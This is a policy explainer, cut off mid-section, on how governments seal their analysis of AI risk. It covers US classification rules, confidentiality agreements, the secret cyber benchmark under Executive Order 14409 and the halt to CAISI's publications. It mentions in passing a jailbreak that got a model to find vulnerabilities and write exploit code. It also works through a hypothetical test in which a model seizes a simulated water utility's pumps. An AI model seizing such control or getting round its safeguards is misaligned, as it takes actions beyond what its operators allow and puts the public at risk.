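# Government secrecy and the public understanding of AI risk policy

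## How governments keep their analysis of AI risk from the public

Government secrecy about AI risk means withholding the test results, intelligence assessments and policy advice that officials use to decide what to do about advanced AI. Several governments now test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They base policy partly on the results, but usually give the public a summary, a short statement or nothing.

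Only some of this material is classified, meaning that a government has formally marked it as damaging to national security if disclosed. Officials also withhold analysis by labelling it controlled but unclassified, by promising confidentiality to an AI company, by claiming a legal privilege for internal advice, or by not publishing it. The term "sealed analysis" covers analysis withheld in any of these five ways. The differences matter to people outside government because they determine who may read the analysis, how long it stays sealed and which official can release it.

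### The bodies that test and assess

The main civilian AI tester in the United States is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. Its independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources.

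The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and much of the US government's cyber defence. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, it decides which AI models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The threshold comes from a classified benchmarking process (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Intelligence assessment staffs, such as the National Intelligence Council in Washington and the Joint Intelligence Organisation in London, write about foreign AI programmes and threats, mostly for readers with security clearances.

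Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. As a regulator, the AI Office can demand documents, whereas CAISI and UK AISI depend largely on companies to give them access, so the companies have a say in what the testers may publish.

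### Classification in the United States

Presidents set almost all American classification rules. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs nearly everything else.

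The order still applied in autumn 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, issued guidance under it throughout the year. In March, ISOO (2026) told agencies that the order governs classified information they put on AI systems, and in September, ISOO (2026) still used the order's definition of classified information. Neither notice mentions an amendment or a successor. But a president could replace the order by signing a new one, so section numbers are worth checking against ISOO's latest notices.

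An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, meaning the power to declare something secret for the first time.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. Three of them fit AI testing easily: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.
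- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The order applies only to information the government owns or controls, so it generally does not cover an evaluation that a company runs on its own model for its own purposes.

The three levels differ only in how much harm disclosure is expected to do to national security. Confidential requires an expectation of "damage", Secret of "serious damage" and Top Secret of "exceptionally grave damage". The order contains no scale for telling these apart. Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must leave the information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. But members of the public cannot sue over a breach of that last rule, because the order expressly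 creates no right to do so.

Under the damage test, the classifier must be able to describe the damage but need not write the description on the document. The marking must give a concise reason, but citing one of the eight categories is enough. Someone who later obtains a redacted page may therefore learn that it concerned "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" without learning what harm the official had in mind.

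The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials with a written delegation can classify information. In an August 2026 notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials have this authority. It also acknowledged that material is often overclassified, meaning that it fails the legal test for classification, or is classified at too high a level or for too long.

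People other than these officials make most classification decisions. Anyone with access who summarises or quotes classified material must carry its marking into the new document, which is called derivative classification. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, according to figures cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute. ISOO has published no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were too poor. The ratio suggests how one early decision about AI can spread. If a benchmark is classified, a policy paper that reports a model's score on it may have to be classified too. However, under the order, an author whose document has only a small classified part should, whenever practicable, put that part in a separate addendum and leave the rest unclassified.

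The White House order also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. A testing unit that missed a dangerous capability could not lawfully classify its report to hide the mistake. It could classify the same report because the capability is dangerous, however, and an outsider would have trouble telling which was the real reason. The order encourages people with authorised access to challenge improper classification, and it forbids retribution against them. ISOO's director can also require an agency to declassify information, though the agency can appeal to the president. Both safeguards work best when someone who has already read the document objects to its classification.

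#### When classification ends, and who can end it

No information may stay classified indefinitely. The official who classifies it sets a date or event for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year they become 25 years old, even if no one has reviewed them.

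Agency heads can exempt specific information under nine headings, including current infrastructure vulnerabilities and information that would help with weapons of mass destruction. Exempt records generally stay classified until they are 50 years old, and a few until they are 75. Referrals add delay because an agency that finds another agency's information in a file has to send it to that agency for a decision. Harper blames such referrals for releases that stall for decades. ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) gave reviewers new guidance in July on which historical material to refer to the State Department.

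Before those dates, the official who classified the information can declassify it, as can that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify intelligence sources, methods and activities after consulting the head of the agency that produced the material. The president has broader power. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Trump had allowed the acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, to declassify whatever he wanted, and that a former official feared exposure of cyber exploits and foreign relationships. The same few people can therefore decide whether information stays fully secret or is suddenly disclosed. By October a new director, Jay Clayton, was also coordinating the administration's AI policy, according to CNA.

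Members of the public can request a review of a classified document and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, for which ISOO (2026) issued revised procedures. The review does not cover information that originated with the sitting president's White House staff. If CAISSI's officials do move to the White House, some of what they write there could be exempt from review while the president remains in office.

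### Withholding without classification

Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as material that the government creates or possesses and that requires protection but is not classified. An official cannot invent a CUI category, because the restriction has to come from a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The detailed rules are in part 2002 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). In September 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reminded agencies that all CUI needs a specific date or event when the control ends, and that they must have a process for people to challenge the label. The agency that applied the label can remove it.

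Marking a record as controlled unclassified information (CUI) does not in itself entitle an agency to withhold it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a legislative proposal by the Pentagon that would let the defence secretary withhold the department's CUI from requesters. If Congress agreed, the CUI label would become almost a fourth level of classification, but without the test of whether disclosure could damage national security.

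Confidentiality agreements protect the company as well as the state. An AI developer that hands over an unreleased model wants assurance that testers will not publish its trade secrets or its safety weaknesses. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes early government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The company can release its own information, and the company and the government agency can agree to release more. The agency usually cannot release information alone, even when it did the testing and believes the public should know the result. There is a fair case for this arrangement, since participation is voluntary and a company that expected exposure might stop cooperating.

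Officials can withhold advice by claiming privilege. Deliberative privilege covers the opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision, but generally not the facts they rely on. Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice, and executive privilege covers certain confidential communications of the president. An agency can waive deliberative and attorney-client privilege, and the president can waive executive privilege. Courts can overrule a claim to any of them. Under FOIA, deliberative privilege stops applying once a record is 25 years old, but attorney-client privilege has no such limit.

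Privilege claims widened in November 2026, when Trump signed an order directing federal contractors to notify the White House before they share information with Congress and to withhold whatever the administration considers confidential. Contractors who disobey risk losing their contracts, according to *As Democrats Pledge 'Accountability,' Trump Tries to Limit What Federal Contractors Can*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams that quotes Reuters on the legal position. The order is not specific to AI, but it may well apply to AI developers, because OpenAI and Google were among eight companies that signed agreements in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov.

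A government needs no legal basis to simply leave its analysis unpublished. CAISSI stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August 2026, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit, according to ABC News. The unit's head could resume publication, or a superior could order it, unless another restriction applies. Unlike a classified document, an unpublished one may have no marking, reason or expiry date, so outsiders may have no stated reason to contest.

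### Britain and the European Union

British officials classify documents as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Most government work is Official, and the "sensitive" marking within that tier is roughly equivalent to Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) in the United States. The department that produced a document can change its marking, and the marking does not determine whether a freedom of information request succeeds. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for intelligence staff to disclose anything about their work without authorisation, and for other officials and government contractors to make damaging disclosures in fields such as defence and international relations. Departments normally transfer historical records to the National Archives within 20 years, but they can get permission to keep sensitive ones.

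In the European Union, the central provision is Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The duty has no expiry date. A company can consent to the release of its own secrets, and EU trade secrets law makes an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies against leaks, but some of the evidence behind a European decision may never reach an archive as a result.

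### One test result, sealed five ways

Suppose that in March 2027 a CAISSI tester gives an unreleased model access to a simulated water utility, and the model seizes control of the pumps in 9 of 20 runs.

Suppose a tester gets a result in 2027 that she thinks is dangerous but has no authority to classify. She must protect it as if it were classified and send it to an agency with an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. The agency then has 30 days to decide. If an NSA official marks the result Secret, only people with a clearance and a need to know can read it. It would stay secret until March 2037 by default, but the official could choose a date as late as March 2052. An exemption for current infrastructure vulnerabilities might keep it secret until the end of 2077, though someone would have to argue that a flaw from 2027 had still not been fixed.

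If the same result were marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI), it could circulate among federal staff and contractors who need it for government work. The restrictions would end on a stated date or after a stated event, perhaps when the utility's supplier has fixed the weakness. Someone could obtain the result earlier through a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request if no exemption applied.

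Under a confidentiality agreement, only the testers, the company and the officials named in the agreement could read the results. The company could publish the "9 of 20" figure in its own safety report the next day, but CAISSI would have to wait for consent or for the agreement to lapse. If the agreement were a cooperative research and development agreement, a common federal contract for joint work with industry, the law would let the government keep jointly produced results confidential for up to five years, until about March 2032. The company's trade secrets would stay protected after that.

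Privilege would cover a memo that used the result to recommend asking the company for a delay. The officials involved and their lawyers could read it, and the recommendation could stay private until March 2052. The figure is a fact, so the agency might have to release it and black out only the advice.

If CAISI merely left the report on its server, any colleague with access could read it, and the unit would never face a deadline to publish it. A reporter could immediately request it under FOIA if she knew about the test.

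These restrictions can also overlap. The Secret marking might expire in 2037 while the company's trade secrets remained protected. A requester who had waited ten years for declassification would then have to argue separately about commercial confidentiality.

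## Finding out what analysis exists and which decisions depend on it

The reporter who wanted the water-utility test already knew that it had taken place. Most outsiders first have to establish that an analysis exists, and then find out which decision officials based on it. There is usually better evidence that an analysis exists than of how it was used, because governments create records when they commission work but seldom explain what they did with it.

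### Traces of sealed analysis

| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An order with a deadline for a secret product | Strong proof that a president or agency head commissioned the product, and from whom | Whether anyone finished it, and what it contains |
| A reference to a classified annex | Strong proof that a sealed document existed at signing | Nearly everything about its contents |
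| A halted publication series | Strong proof of the halt, since anyone can check the dates | The reason, and whether the work continued in private |
| A withdrawn web page | Strong proof of the removal if an internet archive has copies from before and after; weak proof otherwise | Who wanted the page gone, and why |
| A company's statement | Good evidence of what the company itself received, did or agreed to | Whether the company describes the government's reasoning fairly |
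| Reporting from unnamed sources | Anything from a lead to fairly good evidence, depending on how many sources there are, how close they were to events and whether they agree independently | The sources' motives, and details that no document confirms |

News reports also need tracing to their origin, because several headlines may come from one set of interviews. The Associated Press story on CAISSI, for example, ran on several sites but counts as one source. The story about officials moving to the White House also counts once, because the Reuters version summarized a report by The Information.

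The best-known annex in AI policy is part of the National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2024. He published the main text but kept the annex classified. The main text says only that the annex covers sensitive national security issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It gives more detail about testing. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the main contact for developers who volunteered their models, and he ordered the NSA to develop the capacity to run classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. The idea of a secret cyber benchmark was therefore probably not new in 2026.

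In Executive Order 14409 (2026), which has no annex, Trump ordered officials to produce secret material after he signed the order. Outsiders can read these instructions but have to find out whether anyone carried them out. They can be sure that the 2024 annex exists but know almost nothing about what it required.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the text nearly matched a draft Politico had published on 22 May. However, her quotation from section 3 omits "classified", the word that matters most to someone looking for sealed analysis. The White House text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, is the version to quote.

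Section 3 set a 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August. It assigned the work to three officials: the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the NSA's director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the commerce secretary, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is part of NIST, but the order does not name it. Most of these offices should have drafts and comments, so researchers can look for them there.

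Clause (a) sets up the classified benchmark and lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other defence officials. Commerce is not on this list. Its standards institute could comment on the design of the process but has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

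The agencies are to share "such assessments" with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company might therefore learn how its model scored, although the clause does not mention sharing the threshold. Outside academics also have some basis for asking to see the assessments, but they would need a clearance to see anything classified. The clause covers only cyber capabilities, so it is not evidence that the government has a secret benchmark for biological weapons or for models that escape human control.

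Clause (b) covers the voluntary framework, which the order does not call classified. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government confidential access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. The access period comes before release to those partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The public might get the model much later.

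The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. It also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. This is a significant gap because that choice determines who can defend their systems with the strongest models first.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model, but section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict two models that were already on the market.

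The order does not require anyone to publish the framework, the threshold, the names of covered models or the results of a review, nor does it require an unclassified summary or a report to Congress. Section 3 uses the verbs "develop", "maintain" and "design", whereas elsewhere in the order CISA has to "release" directives on cyber defence. The difference may only reflect how agencies normally issue directives, but an official who withholds the framework is not disobeying the order.

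Models that companies use only internally may also fall outside the arrangement, because the access period depends on a planned release. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the pro-administration think tank America First Policy Institute, calls this a loophole and estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It concedes that the reference to models "under development" might cover some internal models, and that it is unclear whether this involves government testing. If the loophole is real, the government's own analysis has a gap that releasing all the classified results would not fill.

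### The halt to CAISI's publications

About a week after the signing, administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, who heads the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, attributed this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

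The halt is well established. Anyone can check the dates on a unit's publications, and in November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) stated without attribution that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The evidence about who ordered the halt is weaker. According to the Journal, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, and some of the paper's sources may have shared that resentment. A White House spokeswoman praised his work, but her quoted reply neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

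A staff shortage could be an innocent explanation for the lack of reports from CAISI. The White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival in April, and his successor left after a few months. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards on one of the company's models. If that is right, CAISI was still producing findings that month, though the best public evidence that it had unpublished results comes from a company whose product it tested.

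The reported reason for the halt also does not fit later events well. The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, and the main work was due by 1 August, but CAISSI was still not publishing in November. Implementation may have taken longer than planned, or officials may have decided to make the pause permanent.

The Journal's sources also said that White House officials had told CAISI to remove a web page announcing that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A researcher could compare archived copies of CAISI's site from May and June to check whether the page existed and roughly when it disappeared, but the reason for its removal would still depend on the unnamed sources.

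A public memorandum on AI in national security agencies, which Trump signed in June, provides further evidence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as a plan to speed up the agencies' use of AI while keeping systems controllable. According to the Journal, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. That section and the consultation lists in Executive Order 14409 make it likely that responsibility for testing was moving towards the security agencies, whatever Cairncross personally said to CAISI.

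### Decisions made before the framework existed

The government intervened in the release of two companies' models in June, while officials were still writing the framework.

#### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

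Accounts of how long this lasted differ because they measure different periods. The controls ran from 12 to 30 June, which is 18 days. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* rounds the episode up to three weeks.

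The government's reasons are much harder to establish than the dates. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic said that it had been given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had also seen a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive. By 30 June it had said that this report was by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

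Anthropic then tested how unusual this was. It found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. On that evidence the jailbreak was minor, but Anthropic chose and ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the result. It also said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's report would show whether the researchers attached any caveats to that judgement.

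The America First Policy Institute gives a broader account of the government's worry, which is that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. It also cites a reportedly leaked version of the Commerce Department's letter. This is consistent with Anthropic's complaint, since a letter can state a general concern without giving evidence for it. Neither account shows that officials had written an assessment comparing Fable 5 with other available models. They may have had one and kept it secret, or acted on Amazon's report and a few conversations. Outsiders should not assume that a secret analysis exists just because a decision would have needed one.

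#### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 case began with a report that relied on a single unnamed source. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to a small group of government-approved partners. The source said the administration was still building its framework for testing models.

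The next day, OpenAI confirmed the main point in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quoted, saying that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The company's account of its own conduct is much better evidence than a claim from one source. The names of the two offices still came only from Axios's source.

Accounts of the government's role in the preview differ. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated", whereas OpenAI describes it as voluntary. OpenAI's wording is the safest guide to what OpenAI did, although a company that has just watched a rival lose two products may not feel free to refuse a government request.

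The limits on GPT 5.6 were gone by 8 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a White House official who denied that the administration had given any clearance: "No such permission is required or granted". Yet a few days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

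Separating the legal powers makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Anthropic was under export controls, so it needed the government to lift them. OpenAI had agreed to a request and could in principle have declined. However, the official overstated the June order by describing it as a bar on mandatory licensing. Clause (c) shows that the order only withholds authority for licensing under section 3.

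No public document connects either decision to the classified threshold for covered frontier models. The Fable 5 directive relied on export controls, and the framework did not yet exist when OpenAI limited its preview. Officials may have used early results from the classified benchmark, but there is no direct evidence that they did. In *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, Whitford (2026) found that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about the lack of openness, and described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. So even companies that dealt directly with the government were unsure what it was looking for.

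### The finished framework

Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether the framework would really be voluntary. The White House announced on Monday 3 August that the framework was final. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would begin using the framework.

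The announcement is good evidence that the framework exists. It is weaker evidence that the NSA had finished the benchmark, which is a separate product under clause (a). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the framework was unclassified but unpublished, which matches the wording of the order. Officials cannot use the legal test for classification to justify withholding an unclassified framework, so they would need another reason, if they need one at all.

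OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the AI framework, according to Constantin. On 4 August, White House staff briefed a wider group of companies on the finished version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. The sources also said that Nvidia staff took part and that the meetings covered open-source models. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

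Events have supported those sources. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had by then written to the White House asking it to publish the framework, and the dispute has since reached court. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticises the secrecy partly on competition grounds, because the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. Like the public, some of the companies that might have to follow the rules had not seen them, while their largest competitors had.

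In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". This is good evidence that a review took place, but it doesn't show what the reviewers found, whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. CBS News pointed out that neither the companies nor the administration has to release results or disclose who took part. Another company's silence about a review is therefore not evidence that it avoided one.

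### Changes from October to December

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anyone searching for government records created since then needs to try both terms, and both CAISI and CAISSI.

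The White House then created a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. It is supposed to settle how the government should handle the technology within 120 days of that date, by 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the system works, the government will collect a large new body of evidence about AI incidents.

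The Force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This looks like the best prospect for a broad official assessment of AI risk. Crowell & Moring describes a report on risks and opportunities that the Force itself will issue within 120 days, which may be the same document. It is also unclear whether the public will be able to read either report, because a promise to "issue" or "deliver" a report is not necessarily a promise to publish it. A researcher should note the February date and ask for both reports.

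CAISI's position also changed, although the evidence is mostly second-hand. The Information said in October that the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also said, as relayed by Reuters, that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the unit. The sources were a White House official and a senior Commerce official.

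The Associated Press relied on two former officials instead. In November it ran a headline saying that staff were reporting to the White House, but the article mentioned only a request that they do so. Both outlets' accounts suggest that the White House was taking more control, and they appear to have different sources, so this is reasonable to believe. Neither outlet published a document showing who now approves CAISI's findings. At the time, the director of CAISI's parent institute was also CAISI's acting head.

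People disagree about what this means for the public. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a better-funded unit might do more testing and still publish none of it. So the first thing to look for is whether the unit starts publishing reports again.

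The most recent trace of such analysis is a phrase in a White House statement. On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of six AI companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that the participants had "reiterated the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secure, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

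The statement proves that the government has a position on the question, but not that a detailed written analysis exists. The NSA does have the expertise and an obvious reason to produce one. "Reiterated" suggests that officials had given the assessment before, so a researcher's next step is to find the earlier version and see who wrote it and what evidence it contains. Even a threat that is neither immediate nor widespread could be serious for particular systems, or for everyone in a few years.

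## Deciding whether an AI finding should be secret

The White House's December statement on cryptography gave the public a conclusion without evidence, which may have been the right choice. If AI companies have found real weaknesses in widely used encryption, explaining how they found them could help someone read other people's messages, while the conclusion alone helps an attacker very little.

Officials face this choice with most AI findings, and they usually face it several times in one document, because some parts of a finding are more dangerous than others. An AI test normally has five parts:

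- the test items, meaning the questions, simulated networks or software flaws that testers put in front of the model
- the method, including the prompts and tools the testers gave the model and any safeguards they switched off
- the result, such as how often the model succeeded
- the threshold, meaning the score at which officials start treating a model as dangerous
- the policy conclusion, meaning what officials decided or recommended because of the result

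An official should ask of each part of an AI finding what harm releasing it would do, to whom, and whether likely adversaries already know it. Who would be harmed matters because release could hurt a hospital's patients, an AI company's sales or a minister's reputation, and only harm to the patients resembles the damage to national security that the law requires for classification.

Outsiders can ask the same questions. They can often search published research to find out what adversaries already know. If officials cannot say which part of a finding is dangerous, they may never have separated that part from the rest.

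### Reasons to withhold

Test items lose much of their value once they are public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. The next model's score will then partly measure memory. A developer could also train on the items deliberately. These risks are a strong reason to withhold the items, but they don't justify withholding the score.

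Publishing test methods can help attackers. To find out the most a model can do, testers write prompts and software that get it to do dangerous work. A full account of these methods would be close to an instruction manual for anyone with a similar model. The harm would depend on whether attackers have such a model, which becomes more likely as cheaper models become more capable.

A cyber test may also uncover a real flaw in software that thousands of organisations use. Computer security researchers generally distrust secrecy, but they usually delay publishing such flaws. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

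Confidentiality can also help the government learn more. If companies stopped volunteering their models for fear of exposure, officials would know less without the public learning any more. This argument is weaker in the European Union, where the AI Office can demand documents. It is also weaker when companies have other reasons to cooperate, as OpenAI did in June after Anthropic lost access to its own market for two models.

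Secrecy has sometimes worked very well. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how in 1940 physicists began withholding papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers used measurements to show that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

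The conditions for secrecy were unusually favourable, because few people knew the measurement and the adversary was wrong without realising it. Officials can seldom count on such conditions with an AI result, since rival laboratories can test similar models themselves.

### Reasons to publish

The German physicists' mistake also illustrates the main drawback of secrecy, which is that outsiders cannot correct errors. If officials had released even a partial assessment of the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, independent researchers could have checked it against Anthropic's tests.

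Computer security researchers came to favour openness through long experience. Hall and colleagues trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. They concede that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and publication teaches other designers to avoid it. They add that open software is safer only if people actually study the code and its developers fix bugs promptly. Similarly, publishing an AI evaluation would do little to correct errors if nobody outside had the skill or computing power to check it.

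Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies punished officials for sharing too much information but seldom rewarded them for sharing it. Representative Christopher Shays quoted this finding when he opened a 2004 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Too Many Secrets* (2005). Secret AI findings raise the same problem outside government, because most water utilities, hospitals and small software makers have no staff with security clearances.

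Officials can also use secrecy to hide failure. At the same hearing, Representative Dennis Kucinich complained that officials had classified an entire army report on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, even though it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. Kucinich was a political opponent of the administration, but his example shows how easily an official can classify embarrassing facts along with a few sensitive ones.

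Too much secrecy can weaken the protection of real secrets. *Rethinking Classification*, part of the federal Moynihan Commission's 1997 report on government secrecy, quotes Justice Potter Stewart's warning that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". An earlier commission, quoted in a text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, warned that overclassification endangers national security by slowing scientific and technological progress.

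Most arguments for secrecy concern test items, methods and unpatched flaws, while most arguments against it concern results and conclusions, so both sides can be right about the same document. They disagree more directly about the threshold. Publishing it lets a developer tune a model to score just below it, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials held two companies to the same standard if it is secret.

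A columnist for the news site Semafor wrote about this dispute after the White House decided not to publish its framework for testing AI models. He accepted that secret methods do not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests car safety that way. But he thought early access to models could give the government a strategic advantage in cyber offence and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thought critics were wrong to suspect concealment, because the science was too immature to leave much to hide. If he is right about the science, that is a reason to publish more, because outside criticism is most useful when a test is immature.

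### The mosaic argument and the Pentagon's weapons reports

Officials sometimes want to withhold a collection of information even though they accept that each item in it is harmless. Their reasoning, called the "mosaic argument", is that an adversary could combine the items into something harmful.

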